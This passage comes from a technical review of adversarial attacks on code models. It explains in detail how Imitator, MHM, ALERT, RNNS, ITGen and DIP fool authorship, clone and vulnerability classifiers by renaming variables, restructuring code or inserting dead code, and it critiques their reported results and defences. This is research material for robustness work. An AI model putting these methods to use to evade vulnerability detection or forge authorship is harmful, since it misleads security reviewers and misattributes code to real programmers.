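        add the sequences to the tree below u
        record each score on every node from its leaf up to the root
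    root = the child of root with the highest average score
```

Selection decides which part of the tree to explore next. Starting at the root, the search moves from parent to child until it reaches a node that it hasn't selected before. It rotates between three rules for choosing the child, which pick the one with the highest average score, the fewest visits, or the highest standard deviation in its scores. The last rule favours branches where some continuations did much better than others.

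In the simulation phase, Imitator generates a batch of random sequences that start from the selected node, each with at most five transformations. It applies each sequence and queries the victim with the resulting program. Short sequences are enough because the victim returns a score for any version of the program, whereas a game often has to be played to the end before the winner is known. The limit also keeps the search manageable, since 36 choices at every step allow about 60 million sequences of length five.

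Expansion adds these sequences to the tree. Sequences that begin with the same transformation share nodes until they first differ.

Backpropagation then carries each score from the end of its sequence up to the root, adding one to the visit count of every node on the way and storing the score there. This step is unrelated to the backward pass that computes gradients in a neural network.

Suppose the victim gives the target author a score of 0.10 for the original program, and the first batch contains these three sequences. The scores are invented.

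| Sequence | Target author's score |
|---|---|
| `for` to `while` | 0.10 |
| `for` to `while`, then `cout` to `printf` | 0.40 |
| `int` to `long` | 0.12 |

The root now has two children. The `while` version has two visits and an average score of 0.25, which includes the score of the longer sequence that passes through it. The `long` version has one visit and an average of 0.12. Hill climbing would have favored `long`, since changing the loop achieves nothing by itself, but the tree search favors `while` because it also takes into account the later changes that can follow.

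After N rounds, the child of the root with the highest average becomes the new root, and the search begins again from there. Imitator therefore commits to only one transformation at a time, even when the search has found a promising longer sequence. It stops when the attack succeeds, after a fixed number of moves, or after several moves in a row without improvement.

### Results on 204 programmers

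Quiring and colleagues used 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming contest. The files were solutions by 204 programmers to the same eight exercises. They reimplemented both attribution methods and tested them on each exercise in turn after training them on the other seven, so a model couldn't succeed by recognising the exercise.

| Victim | Accuracy before attack | Untargeted success | Targeted, with two files by the target | Targeted, without them |
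|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | 90.4% | 99.2% | 77.3% | 71.2% |
| Abuhamad and colleagues | 88.4% | 99.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |

The untargeted attack started only from programs that the victim had attributed correctly, and it succeeded if the victim attributed the changed program to any of the 203 other authors. If the attack fails on 0.8% of these programs, and they make up 90.4% of the test set, the victim still attributes about 0.7% of all programs correctly. The paper's abstract describes this result as a fall in accuracy from over 88% to about 1%.

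For the targeted attack, Quiring and colleagues picked 20 of the programmers at random and tried to disguise each one as each of the others, which gives 380 pairs with eight exercises each. The attack could disguise almost any of them as most of the others, but two were hard to imitate when the classifier was the random forest.

The two sample files helped more against the LSTM, raising the attack's success rate by 12 percentage points, compared with 6 against the random forest. The LSTM's features come only from tokens, so it depends heavily on names and included libraries, which are hard to guess but easy to copy from the samples. Template transformations made up 48% of the edits in impersonations against the LSTM and 38% against the random forest. API changes came second, at 20% and 30%.

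In one successful impersonation, Imitator needed four transformations. It introduced a type alias for `double`, turned the outer `for` loop into a `while` loop, moved a variable's declaration out of the inner loop's header, and replaced `cout` with `printf`. The target author had solved the same exercise with two `while` loops and no type alias, but the attack never saw that solution. The forgery has an alias and keeps its inner `for` loop, so it matched the target's style well enough to fool the model without closely copying the target's own program.

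The 99% figure measures the transformations and the search together. Quiring and colleagues argue that hill climbing would fail, but they don't compare the tree search with hill climbing or with random sequences. In *A Practical Black-box Attack on Source Code Authorship Identification Classifiers* (2021), Liu, Ji and colleagues applied random transformations to 100 programs and caused misattribution in only 12.64% of cases, which is some indirect evidence that guidance matters. However, their transformations overlap only partly with Imitator's, and a fair test would give the random method as many queries as the tree search.

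Liu and colleagues also ran Imitator as a baseline for a competing attack. Against a random forest with the same kinds of features, it succeeded on 88.79% of untargeted and 71.25% of targeted attempts with 204 programmers, and on 75.34% and 55.10% with 1,600. The rates for 204 programmers don't contradict the original results, because Liu and colleagues trained the victim on four files per programmer instead of seven. But both of their experiments used four files, so the drop between them suggests that success on 204 contest programmers may not carry over to much larger groups.

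### How much changes, and whether readers notice

The original programs had 74 lines on average. Most untargeted attacks added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, and most targeted attacks affected no more than ten. These small edits can have side effects on many features. In most of the successful untargeted attacks on the random forest, about half of all features changed. Fewer features changed for the LSTM, whose feature vectors are sparser, with about 12% of entries above zero compared with 53% for the random forest.

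Some attacks on the random forest needed only small changes, often just a few added include statements. These successes may be fragile, because the program compiled without the extra includes and a defender could probably strip them out before running the model. Pierazzi and colleagues list robustness to this kind of preprocessing as a requirement for a realistic attack, alongside preserved behaviour and plausible appearance.

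Quiring and colleagues tested plausibility on 15 people: four undergraduates, six graduate students and five professional computer scientists. Each received nine solutions to the same exercise, all by different authors. Three were unmodified examples for reference. The participants had to sort the other six into original and modified, knowing there were three of each.

The participants classified 60% of the files correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Undergraduates scored 66.7%, graduate students 55.6% and professionals 60.0%, but these groups are too small to compare. Some participants wrongly took unused type aliases or inconsistent use of operators as signs of tampering. Quiring and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to spot. That seems fair for these readers, but 60% is 54 correct answers out of 90, and with so few participants the true rate could plausibly be from about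 50% to 70%. The study also didn't test readers who have the original file, or readers who know the target author's work and have to decide whether that person wrote the forgery.

### What the attack requires

Imitator depends on the victim's scores. If the victim returned only labels, the averages in the tree would give the search almost no guidance. Liu and colleagues call Imitator a "gray-box" attack because it needs these scores. They argue that real services more often return only a label, and they designed their own attack for that case. Quiring and colleagues also tested impersonation through a substitute model, without access to the victim's output, and succeeded in 52% of attempts.

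The number of queries is another concern. Each simulated sequence takes one query, so the total is roughly the number of moves, times the rounds per move, times the sequences per round. For example, a hypothetical search with five moves, 50 rounds per move and 10 sequences per round would take 2,500 queries for a single program. The paper reports neither query counts nor running times, so we can't tell how many queries the 99% success rate required, or how Imitator would do with a limit of a few hundred. Running the sequences in batches saves time but doesn't reduce the number of queries.

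The transformations are specific to C and C++. Java has no `typedef`, `printf` works differently in each language, and Clang can't parse Python. The search algorithm would work with any set of edits, but anyone who uses Imitator as a baseline on another language or task has to supply new transformations. The result then depends on how good those are. The existing transformations also suit contest programs, which are short and have a single author, and many of their lines read input or print answers.

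Fooling the model once also doesn't make a programmer anonymous. Quiring and colleagues point out that anonymity would require a group of developers who are all equally likely to have written the code, which Imitator doesn't guarantee. Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, extended the Imitator framework to evaluate techniques for protecting programmers' identities.

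## Renaming variables with queries alone: MHM, ALERT, RNNS and ITGen

Imitator depends on 36 transformations that its developers wrote by hand for C and C++. An attack that only renames variables needs only a supply of new names and a parser that can find every occurrence of a name. MHM (2020), ALERT (2022), RNNS (2023) and ITGen (2025) are black-box attacks that work this way. All four are untargeted and use score-based access.

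A renaming attack needs a source of candidate names, a way to choose which variable to rename next, and a rule for keeping or discarding a new name. The first three attacks handle these as follows:

| Attack | Source of names | Next variable | When it keeps a new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | random words from a vocabulary | random | always if the score improves, sometimes if it gets worse |
| ALERT | a language model's guesses from the surrounding code | the one that contributes most to the correct prediction | if it lowers the score most among the candidates |
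| RNNS | variable names from real code | the one whose name affects the scores most | if it gives the lowest score so far |

ITGen uses the results of earlier attempts to predict which version of the program to try next.

### MHM: random names and a rule for accepting them

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, based MHM on Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a statistical method from the 1950s. The method wanders through a large set of possibilities by proposing one random step at a time, and its rule for accepting steps makes it spend more time on possibilities with a high weight. MHM (Metropolis-Hastings Modifier) applies this to the versions of a program that differ only in their names. The weight of a version P is

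π(P) ∝ 1 − p(y | P)

where p(y | P) is again the victim's probability for the correct label. Versions that break the rules of the programming language have a weight of zero. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Pick one of the variables or functions that the program declares, at random.
2. Pick a new name at random from a fixed vocabulary, excluding names the program already declares.
3. Replace every occurrence, query the victim with the new version P′, and accept or reject it.

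The general Metropolis-Hastings rule accepts a step with probability

min( 1, π(P′) · Q(P | P′) ÷ π(P) · Q(P′ | P) )

where Q(P′ | P) is the chance of proposing P′ from P. In MHM, a renaming and its reverse are about equally likely to be proposed, so the two Q terms cancel. This leaves

A = min( 1, (1 − p(y | P′)) ÷ (1 − p(y | P)) )

Some examples show how the rule behaves:

| p(y) before | p(y) after | Ratio | Chance of acceptance |
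|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1 | 10% |

MHM always accepts a name that lowers the victim model's probability for the correct label. It sometimes accepts a name that raises this probability, so the search can continue even when every single renaming would do so. The chance of acceptance depends on the probability before the renaming. MHM accepts a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 with a 50% chance, and a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 with a 90% chance.

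If the sampling ran forever, MHM would visit each version in proportion to its weight, but it could still spend most of its time on versions that fail. Suppose one version in 1,000 fools the victim and has a weight of 0.9, while the victim is 99% sure of the correct label for all the others. MHM would then spend only about 8% of its time on versions that work. In practice, it has an iteration limit and needs to find only one version that works, so it behaves more like hill climbing that occasionally accepts a version with a lower weight.

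Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on functionality classification with C and C++ programs from an online judge, a website that automatically marks solutions to programming exercises. The dataset has 104 exercises with 500 solutions each. The victim models were an LSTM with 92.9% accuracy and ASTNN, a network that takes syntax trees as input, with 98.2% accuracy. For each model, the researchers attacked 1,000 programs that it had classified correctly.

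| Attack | Victim | Fools the victim | Valid code among these | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack | LSTM | 92.5% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| MHM | LSTM | 71.3% | 100% | 71.3% |
| MHM | ASTNN | 92.1% | 100% | 92.1% |

GeneticAttack was designed for English sentences and replaces words without regard to the rules of C, so most of its successful adversarial programs didn't compile. It couldn't attack ASTNN, because that model has to parse the program first. The programs MHM generated all compiled and gave the same output as the originals on the test cases.

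The comparison shows little about the effect of MHM's acceptance rule, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version that accepts every renaming or one that accepts only improvements. Random names alone fooled code2vec on about two thirds of programs in the DAMP experiments, so some of MHM's success may come from trying many names. The MHM paper reports that MHM took several hours and GeneticAttack took several days, but not how many queries they made.

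The data may also have made renaming unusually effective. Before training, the researchers replaced every string and number in the programs with a placeholder, which left names as one of the few clues to a program's purpose. In one example, the victim model's prediction changed when MHM renamed `sushu`, the romanised Chinese for "prime number", to `maxindex`.

### ALERT: names that fit the surrounding code

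MHM treats all names as equally good, so its results can look strange. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a one-line C function that checks whether a buffer is empty, where MHM renamed the parameter `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The change fooled the victim model, but a programmer reviewing the code would probably object. Yang and colleagues cite a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which 21.7% of patches were rejected for bad names or violations of coding conventions. Their attack, ALERT (Naturalness Aware Attack), renamed the same parameter to `queue`.

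ALERT gets its candidates from a pre-trained model's ability to restore hidden tokens, the task on which CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were trained. It works through these steps for each place where a variable occurs:

1. Split the name into the pieces that the model uses. For example, `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`.
2. Ask the model for likely replacements for each piece, given the rest of the code.
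3. Combine the replacements into 60 candidate names.
4. Put each candidate into the code, compute the model's vectors for its pieces, and compare them with the vectors for the original pieces. Keep the 30 candidates with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

The second step finds names that fit the context, and the fourth removes those whose meaning is too far from the original name's. ALERT then merges the lists for every place the variable occurs and removes reserved words and other illegal names.

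None of this requires querying the victim, but it does use some knowledge of the victim. The victims in the experiments were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT after further training on a specific task. ALERT takes its candidates from the public versions of those same models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a service is based on would have to guess, and the paper doesn't test what happens if the guess is wrong.

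#### The importance score

MHM picks variables at random, so it can waste queries on names that the victim ignores. ALERT first measures how much each name contributes to the correct prediction. It replaces one occurrence i of the name with a placeholder for an unknown word and computes

IS(i) = p(y | P) − p(y | P without i)

A positive score means that the name at that position helps the victim give the correct answer. The importance of the whole variable is the sum over its occurrences:

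OIS(v) = sum of IS(i) over all occurrences i of v

In the earlier Java program, `count` occurs four times. If hiding these occurrences one at a time lowered the probability of the correct label by 0.02, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, `count` would score 0.12, the sum of the four drops. It would rank above a variable that occurs once and scores 0.08, even though hiding any single occurrence of `count` lowers the probability by less than that. Yang and colleagues compare the score to the gradient in a white-box attack.

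The ranking takes one query per occurrence, plus one for the original program. It is approximate because an attack has to rename all the occurrences of a variable together, and the combined effect may differ from the sum of the individual effects. For example, if the victim model can identify the exercise from any one of the four uses of `count`, hiding only one of them might barely change its output.

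#### A greedy pass, then a genetic algorithm

ALERT starts with the most important variable and tries all its candidate names. If one changes the predicted label, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that gives the lowest probability for the correct label and moves on to the next variable. With six variables and 30 candidates each, this pass needs at most 180 queries after the ranking.

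A greedy pass can miss good combinations of names because it never revisits a variable, and the best new name for the first variable may no longer be the best once the others have changed. So if the greedy pass fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of solutions and recombines them. Each solution assigns a name to every variable.

Suppose the program has variables `a`, `b` and `c`, and the greedy pass found `x`, `y` and `z` as their best replacements. The first population has three members, each making only one of these changes. The algorithm produces new members in two ways. Crossover, which it uses 70% of the time, joins the first part of one list to the last part of another. For example, it can join a list that renames `a` and `b` to one that renames `c`, producing one that renames all three. Mutation gives one randomly chosen variable a random name from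 its candidates.

The algorithm ranks the members by how far they lower the probability of the correct label and discards the weakest to keep the population the same size. It creates 64 new members per generation. The limit is five generations per variable or 10 in total, whichever is larger, so a program with six variables could take 30 generations and 1,920 queries.

### How much ALERT gained over MHM

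Yang and colleagues attacked two victim models on each of three tasks. For the baseline, they changed MHM so that it drew its names from ALERT's candidates, and called this version MHM-NS. They limited it to 100 iterations, because more than 95% of its successes in a small trial came within that limit. The table gives the success rates:

| Task | Victim | MHM-NS | ALERT, greedy pass only | ALERT |
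|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

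Since both attacks used the same names, the difference in their results comes from the search. ALERT did better on all six victims, by an average of 14 percentage points for CodeBERT and 19 for GraphCodeBERT. The authorship test set has only 132 files, and the percentages are consistent with 109 attacked programs, so the 16.5-point gain on CodeBERT would be a difference of 18 programs.

Most of the gain came from the greedy pass, which needed 82.57% fewer queries than MHM-NS, while the full attack needed 49.62% fewer. If MHM-NS used 1,000 queries, the greedy pass would use about 174 and the full attack about 504. The genetic algorithm nearly triples the number of queries and raises the average success rate by five to seven points.

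The paper's summary describes these results as a gain over MHM, but they don't show that ALERT succeeds more often than the original MHM, which can use any name in its vocabulary. Restricting MHM to natural names could lower its success rate considerably, and later results suggest that it does.

The original MHM does appear in the paper's user study. Four people with computer science degrees and at least four years of programming experience rated changed programs from 1 to 5 on whether the new name looked natural and preserved the original meaning. ALERT's programs averaged 3.95, and MHM-NS's scored slightly lower. The paper gives two averages for the original MHM, 2.18 and 1.86, both far below the other scores. Since MHM and MHM-NS search in the same way, the improvement in naturalness must come mainly from the candidate names.

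The study covered 100 short C functions on which all three attacks had succeeded. Participants saw each original next to its changed version, with the changed variables highlighted, so their ratings measure how good the names are. The Imitator study instead tested whether readers would notice an attack unprompted.

### RNNS: predicting which names to try

ALERT tests every candidate on the victim model, which is practical only because the list is short. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* that a short list of similar names limits the success rate. Their attack, RNNS, collects a much larger set of names and uses the results of earlier attempts to decide which ones to test.

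RNNS extracts every variable name from a dataset of real code and converts each one into a vector, using an encoder that is independent of the victim model and trained on a public collection of code. Names that occur in similar contexts should have similar vectors, so the attack can move through the vector space in a particular direction, much as DAMP does with gradients. Searching this space requires no queries to the victim.

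To choose the next variable, RNNS replaces each variable in turn with 16 fixed names of one to five characters and records the victim's probabilities for all the classes. It then computes

uncertainty(v) = average over all classes of the variance of that class's probability

and starts with the variable that has the highest value. ALERT's importance score measures how much the victim loses when a name is hidden, while this one measures how much the scores vary when the name changes. It can rank a variable highly even if all 16 names made the victim more confident of the correct answer. The price is 16 queries per variable, or 96 for a program with six variables.

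The search for a new name then runs in rounds. RNNS keeps track of the two most recent names that set a new low for the probability of the correct label. Let E(current) and E(previous) be their vectors. It calculates the step between them and blends it with the steps from earlier rounds:

Δ = E(current) − E(previous)

D ← 0.8 · D + 0.2 · Δ

seed = E(current) + D

The seed is a point slightly beyond the current name, in the direction of earlier improvements. Real name vectors have many dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose the previous name is at (0.2, 0.5), the current one is at (0.7, 0.4), and D starts at zero. Then Δ is (0.5, −0.1), D becomes (0.10, −0.02), and the seed is (0.80, 0.38). If the attack then finds a better name at (0.8, 0.5), Δ is (0.1, 0.1), D becomes (0.10, 0.004), and the seed moves to (0.90, 0.504). If a round finds nothing better, D still moves towards Δ, so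 the next seed lies a little farther out. The first round has no history, so the attack begins near the original name.

RNNS next excludes names that differ too much from the original in meaning (cosine similarity of 0.85 or less) or length (a difference of four or more characters). It takes the 60 remaining names closest to the seed, tests them on the victim, and keeps one only if it gives the lowest probability so far. It runs up to six rounds for each variable, which can take 360 queries.

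The attack still has to test every name on the shortlist that the prediction produces. RNNS also assumes that a direction which helped once will keep helping. That seems plausible when a victim associates a group of related names with one label, but the victim's scores don't have to change smoothly across a space built by a different model. Unlike MHM, RNNS never accepts a worse score, and unlike ALERT, it has no second search that revisits earlier choices. Zhang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't backtrack and that several of its settings must be chosen by hand.

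### Results on 18 victim models

Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested the attacks on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, each trained further on six tasks, which gives 18 victims. Three of the tasks are functionality classification in Java, Python and C. This table averages the paper's results over the three models for each task:

| Task | ALERT | MHM | RNNS | Queries: ALERT | Queries: MHM | Queries: RNNS |
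|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 22.8% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 1,994 | 844 | 895 |
| Vulnerability detection | 67.7% | 70.7% | 80.1% | 807 | 582 | 446 |
| Authorship attribution | 52.9% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 996 | 708 | 899 |
| Java exercises | 49.8% | 50.2% | 70.4% | 1,058 | 1,005 | 906 |
| Python exercises | 54.3% | 49.3% | 72.8% | 623 | 988 | 636 |
| C exercises | 51.3% | 47.4% | 68.1% | 645 | 615 | 623 |
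| Average | 49.8% | 52.7% | 68.2% | 1,021 | 790 | 734 |

RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18 victims. The largest gap was on clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, where RNNS succeeded on 41.28% of programs and MHM and ALERT on only about 10%. RNNS used the fewest queries on eight victims, MHM on six and ALERT on four, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that RNNS is more efficient in all cases.

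The original MHM also beat ALERT on 10 of the 18 victims. For CodeBERT on authorship attribution, MHM succeeded on 64.70% of programs here, compared with 19.27% for MHM-NS in the ALERT paper. Each team trained its own victims, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests much of MHM's strength comes from its unnatural names. ALERT searches better than MHM when both use the same names, but keeping its names natural leaves it far fewer to choose from.

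#### Where the gain over MHM and ALERT comes from

RNNS changed both the set of candidate names and the search, and the paper doesn't fully separate their effects. It doesn't test an attack that picks 60 names at random from the same set, but it does try two other search methods on that set, against CodeBERT on three tasks. Particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of solutions moves towards the best ones found so far, succeeded on 47% to 64% of programs, compared with 69% to 75% for RNNS, and needed four to seven times as many queries. A method based on locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar items to avoid testing them all, used about half as many queries as RNNS but succeeded on only 19% to 32%. These results suggest that the search matters, though both of the other methods were designed for ordinary text.

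Removing the limits on meaning and length raised RNNS's success rate against all 18 victims, by between 2 and 18 percentage points, and usually reduced the number of queries. The biggest differences were on authorship attribution, where the success rate against CodeBERT rose from 73.39% to 91.74%.

Even with the limits, it is hard to say how natural the names are. RNNS renamed between three and four variables per successful attack on average, while MHM and ALERT renamed between five and six. RNNS's new names differed in length from the originals by about two characters, which was less than MHM's did, but ALERT's were usually even closer. These figures don't measure whether a name makes sense. In one Java example, RNNS changed `b` to `h`, which few people would object to. But a name such as `queue` has to fit what the variable does, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues did not ask programmers to judge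 whether the new names fit.

RNNS is also a poor targeted attack. When it had to make CodeBERT attribute code to a particular one of 66 authors, it succeeded only 6.4% of the time.

#### A defence that held against old examples

The tests on defended models are also relevant to one of ALERT's claims. Yang and colleagues further trained their victim models on ALERT's adversarial examples. The retrained CodeBERT models then correctly classified 87.59% of ALERT's earlier adversarial examples, all of which the original models had misclassified. But those examples were made to fool the original models, and an attacker could search for new ones that fool the retrained models.

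Zhang, Ma and colleagues attacked three of the retrained CodeBERT models. On clone detection, RNNS's success rate was 12.90%, compared with 46.50% on their own undefended model. On authorship attribution, it was 51.88%, compared with 73.39%. But on vulnerability detection, RNNS succeeded on 95.37% of programs and MHM on 92.23%, more than either achieved on the undefended model. The victim models came from different teams, so these results don't prove that the extra training made the model weaker, but they do show that resistance to stored examples doesn't reliably predict resistance to a new attack.

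The MHM paper used the stricter test. Zhang, Li and colleagues retrained the victim models from scratch with 2,000 adversarial examples added to the training data, then ran MHM on them again. The attack's success rate fell from 71.3% to 46.4% on the LSTM and from 92.1% to 54.7% on ASTNN.

### ITGen: learning from failed attempts

In 2023, *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* compared five black-box attacks and found that renaming variables inside `for` and `if` statements was most likely to change a prediction. Its own attack, BeamAttack, groups variables by the kind of statement they occur in and starts with the most promising group. It uses beam search, which keeps several of the best versions of the program at each step, so one bad early choice is less likely to ruin the attack. The study reports that BeamAttack succeeds more often than ALERT, with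 fewer queries.

Huang, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models*, argue that these methods make little use of what failed attempts reveal. The methods rank the variables by an importance score or by context, then replace them one after another. An early ranking can lead the search into a dead end, and testing many similar versions wastes queries.

Their attack, ITGen, represents each version of the program as a bit vector, a list of zeros and ones. It combines these vectors with the victim's responses to earlier versions and uses Bayesian optimisation to predict which version to try next. Bayesian optimisation is a standard way to search when every test is expensive. It usually works as follows:

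1. Test a few versions and record their scores.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score of any untested version, along with how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Test the version that looks most worthwhile, either because its predicted score is good or because the model knows little about that region.
4. Add the result to the data and repeat from step 2.

The statistical model takes little compute to run, so it can compare thousands of versions for each query to the victim. It plays a similar role to a substitute model, but it only has to predict the scores for different versions of one program.

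To see why a bit vector is useful here, suppose each bit stands for one possible renaming. A program with six variables and 30 candidates for each would need 180 bits, and a version that makes two changes would have two ones. The scores in this table are invented:

| Version | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|
| original | 0.98 |
| rename `count` | 0.97 |
| rename `N` | 0.97 |
| rename both | 0.70 |
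| rename `temp` | 0.98 |

None of these attempts changes the label, so an attack that checks only for a changed label gets no information from them. ALERT's greedy pass would use the scores to choose a name for the current variable, but wouldn't go back to reconsider a pair. A model fitted to the whole table can learn that renaming `count` and `N` together matters far more than either change alone, and can favour untested versions that include both. Because each vector describes a whole version, the search can also change several names at once, without following a fixed order of variables.

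RNNS also learns from earlier attempts, but more narrowly. It keeps a search direction for one variable, based on names that improved the score, and starts again for the next variable. Names that made no difference leave the direction unchanged and have no other effect on the search. Bayesian optimisation also learns from failed attempts, which lower the predicted value of similar versions.

Huang and colleagues tested ITGen on nine victim models, for classification and text generation. They report that it improves the attack success rate by an average of 47.98% over ALERT and 69.70% over BeamAttack. These are presumably relative gains, so if ALERT succeeded on 30% of programs, for example, ITGen would succeed on about 44%.

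The gain seems to depend heavily on the task and the victims. When Duan and colleagues ran both attacks on clone detection in 2026, ITGen succeeded on 20.65% of programs and ALERT on 17.85%, a relative gain of about 16%. ITGen was among the fastest attacks in that test and used few queries, so the statistical model doesn't seem to add much running time. ITGen's main disadvantage, which MHM, ALERT and RNNS share, is that it can only rename identifiers, so it can't change a prediction that the victim bases on the structure of the code.

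### What has come since

The original experiments for all four attacks used fairly small models. MHM attacked models that predate pre-trained transformers for code, and ALERT and RNNS attacked models from 2020 and 2021. Their success rates don't measure how well the attacks work on the much larger language models that programmers use now.

*XOXO* (2025) tested a later attack, GCGS, on some of those. GCGS searches a graph in which each step applies one behaviour-preserving transformation to the program. Its success rate averaged 75.72% over five tasks and eleven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, and training the victims on adversarial examples did not stop it. The tasks and victims differ from those in the RNNS experiments, so the similar averages don't show that the two attacks are equally strong.

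Most other successors combine renaming with changes to the code's structure. CODA, from *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), borrows structures and names from programs with a different label. *HogVul*, a 2026 attack on vulnerability detectors, uses particle swarm optimisation to search for both kinds of edit together. Strike, by Duan and colleagues, also combines the two, and in their clone-detection test it succeeded on 35.50% of programs, compared with 24.55% for CODA and 20.65% for ITGen.

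## Inserting and restructuring code: from dead code to candidates written by language models

Renaming attacks have few names to change when a function has only one or two local variables, and they can't change a prediction that depends on the code's structure. Several later attacks therefore insert lines that have no effect, or rewrite loops and branches in an equivalent form, as Imitator does with its style changes.

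The attacks in this table are all black-box and untargeted. DIP and GraphCodeAttack only insert code, while the other three also rename variables.

| Attack | Structural change | Source of the new code | Why behaviour should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIP | adds an unused string | statements from other programs | by construction |
| GraphCodeAttack | adds code that never runs | patterns linked to the victim's predictions | by construction, with a syntax check |
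| CODA | rewrites loops, branches, arithmetic and constants | similar programs from another class | by construction, if the rules are applied correctly |
| HogVul | rewrites loops and branches | fixed rules | assumed from the rules |
| Strike | inserts, rewrites and reorders statements | a large language model | static checks, plus test runs on one dataset |

### DIP: one unused string

Na, Choi and Lee (2023) chose to insert dead code in *DIP* because it can go almost anywhere, whereas converting a loop requires a program that has one. They also wanted to avoid a mistake that renaming attacks can make. In one of their examples, ALERT renamed the Java variable `out` to `url` and also turned `System.out.println` into `System.url.println`, which doesn't compile.

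DIP takes a statement from another program and stores it as text in a variable that nothing uses. Suppose the original program is this short Java method:

```
static int add(int[] a) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int x : a) {
        sum += x;
    }
    return sum;
}
```

DIP might change it as follows (the inserted statement is invented):

```
static int add(int[] a) {
    int sum = 0;
    String sum_2 = "out.writeInt(header.length);";
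    for (int x : a) {
        sum += x;
    }
    return sum;
}
```

Java never executes the text between the quotation marks, so the method returns the same number. But the victim model's input now includes words such as `writeInt` and `header`, which may change its prediction.

The attack works in five steps:

1. Put ten placeholder tokens after each statement in turn, and measure how much each insertion changes the vector that CodeBERT computes for the whole program. Rank the positions from the largest change to the smallest.
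2. Pick 30 other programs at random and sort them by how little they resemble the original, again using CodeBERT's vectors.
3. From each of these programs, take the statement that contains the token with the highest attention score. This score reflects how much CodeBERT draws on the token when it processes the rest of the code.
4. Wrap each statement in a string variable, named after the most frequent variable in the original program with `_2` added.
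5. Insert one of these lines at the first position and query the victim. If the label doesn't change, remove the line and try the next one, then move on to the next position.

The first four steps use the public version of CodeBERT and don't query the victim. In the fifth, DIP needs only the victim's predicted label, unlike MHM, ALERT, RNNS and ITGen. A program with 20 possible positions could take up to 600 queries, but the final program always differs from the original by one line.

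Assigning text to a new variable does not affect the rest of the program, so DIP preserves behaviour by construction. Na and colleagues slightly overstate when they claim that the result always compiles. Java rejects a statement placed directly after a `return`, and any quotation marks inside the copied statement need special treatment. The inserted line must also be valid in the program's language. An example of DIP's output in *HogVul* adds `string m_2 = ...` to a C function, but C has no built-in type called `string`.

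#### Results and the effect of each step

Na and colleagues tested DIP on three tasks with CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. This table averages the results over the three models:

| Task | DIP | ALERT | MHM | Queries: DIP | Queries: ALERT | Queries: MHM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 38.4% | 19.9% | 9.7% | 45 | 580 | 599 |
| Vulnerability detection | 48.0% | 41.7% | 39.3% | 60 | 243 | 367 |
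| Authorship attribution | 45.5% | 40.7% | 26.3% | 213 | 497 | 635 |

DIP had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries on all nine victims. Its largest lead in success rate was on clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, where it succeeded on 36.6% of programs and ALERT on 9.2%.

The vulnerability detection results understate how well all three attacks work, because Na and colleagues divide by the number of all test programs, including those that the victim misclassified before the attack. CodeBERT classified only 63.3% of the functions correctly, so no attack on it could score higher than that, and DIP's 44.6% corresponds to about 70% of the functions it could attack. The query counts, however, make the attacks look more efficient than they are, because they leave out failed attempts, in which DIP tries every line at every position.

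Ranking the positions and statements saves queries but doesn't seem to make more attacks succeed. When Na and colleagues chose the statements at random instead of by attention score, DIP succeeded on 47.0% of programs in the CodeBERT clone-detection test, compared with 46.7% for the full method, and the average number of queries rose from 20 to 110. Choosing the positions at random left the success rate at 46.7% and raised the average number of queries to about 30.

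The content of the string matters much more. Ten consecutive tokens from another program gave a success rate of 42.7%, while ten tokens from scattered places gave 21.1%. English text succeeded on 0.1% of programs, perhaps because strings often contain English and the model has learned to handle it.

The inserted line is easy to find, though, because it declares a local variable that nothing uses, and many compilers and code editors already warn about those. A defender could delete such variables before running the model. Na and colleagues argue that dead code is hard to detect because no algorithm can decide in general whether a piece of code will ever run, but finding an unused local variable is a much simpler problem. Further training also helps if it includes DIP's own examples. Training on them reduced the attack's success rate from 46.7% to 15.0%, while training on ALERT's examples reduced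 it only to 41.5%.

### GraphCodeAttack: patterns that go with the wrong answer

DIP chooses the statements it inserts without any information about the victim model. GraphCodeAttack first identifies which code constructs tend to occur with which predictions, then inserts constructs associated with a different prediction.

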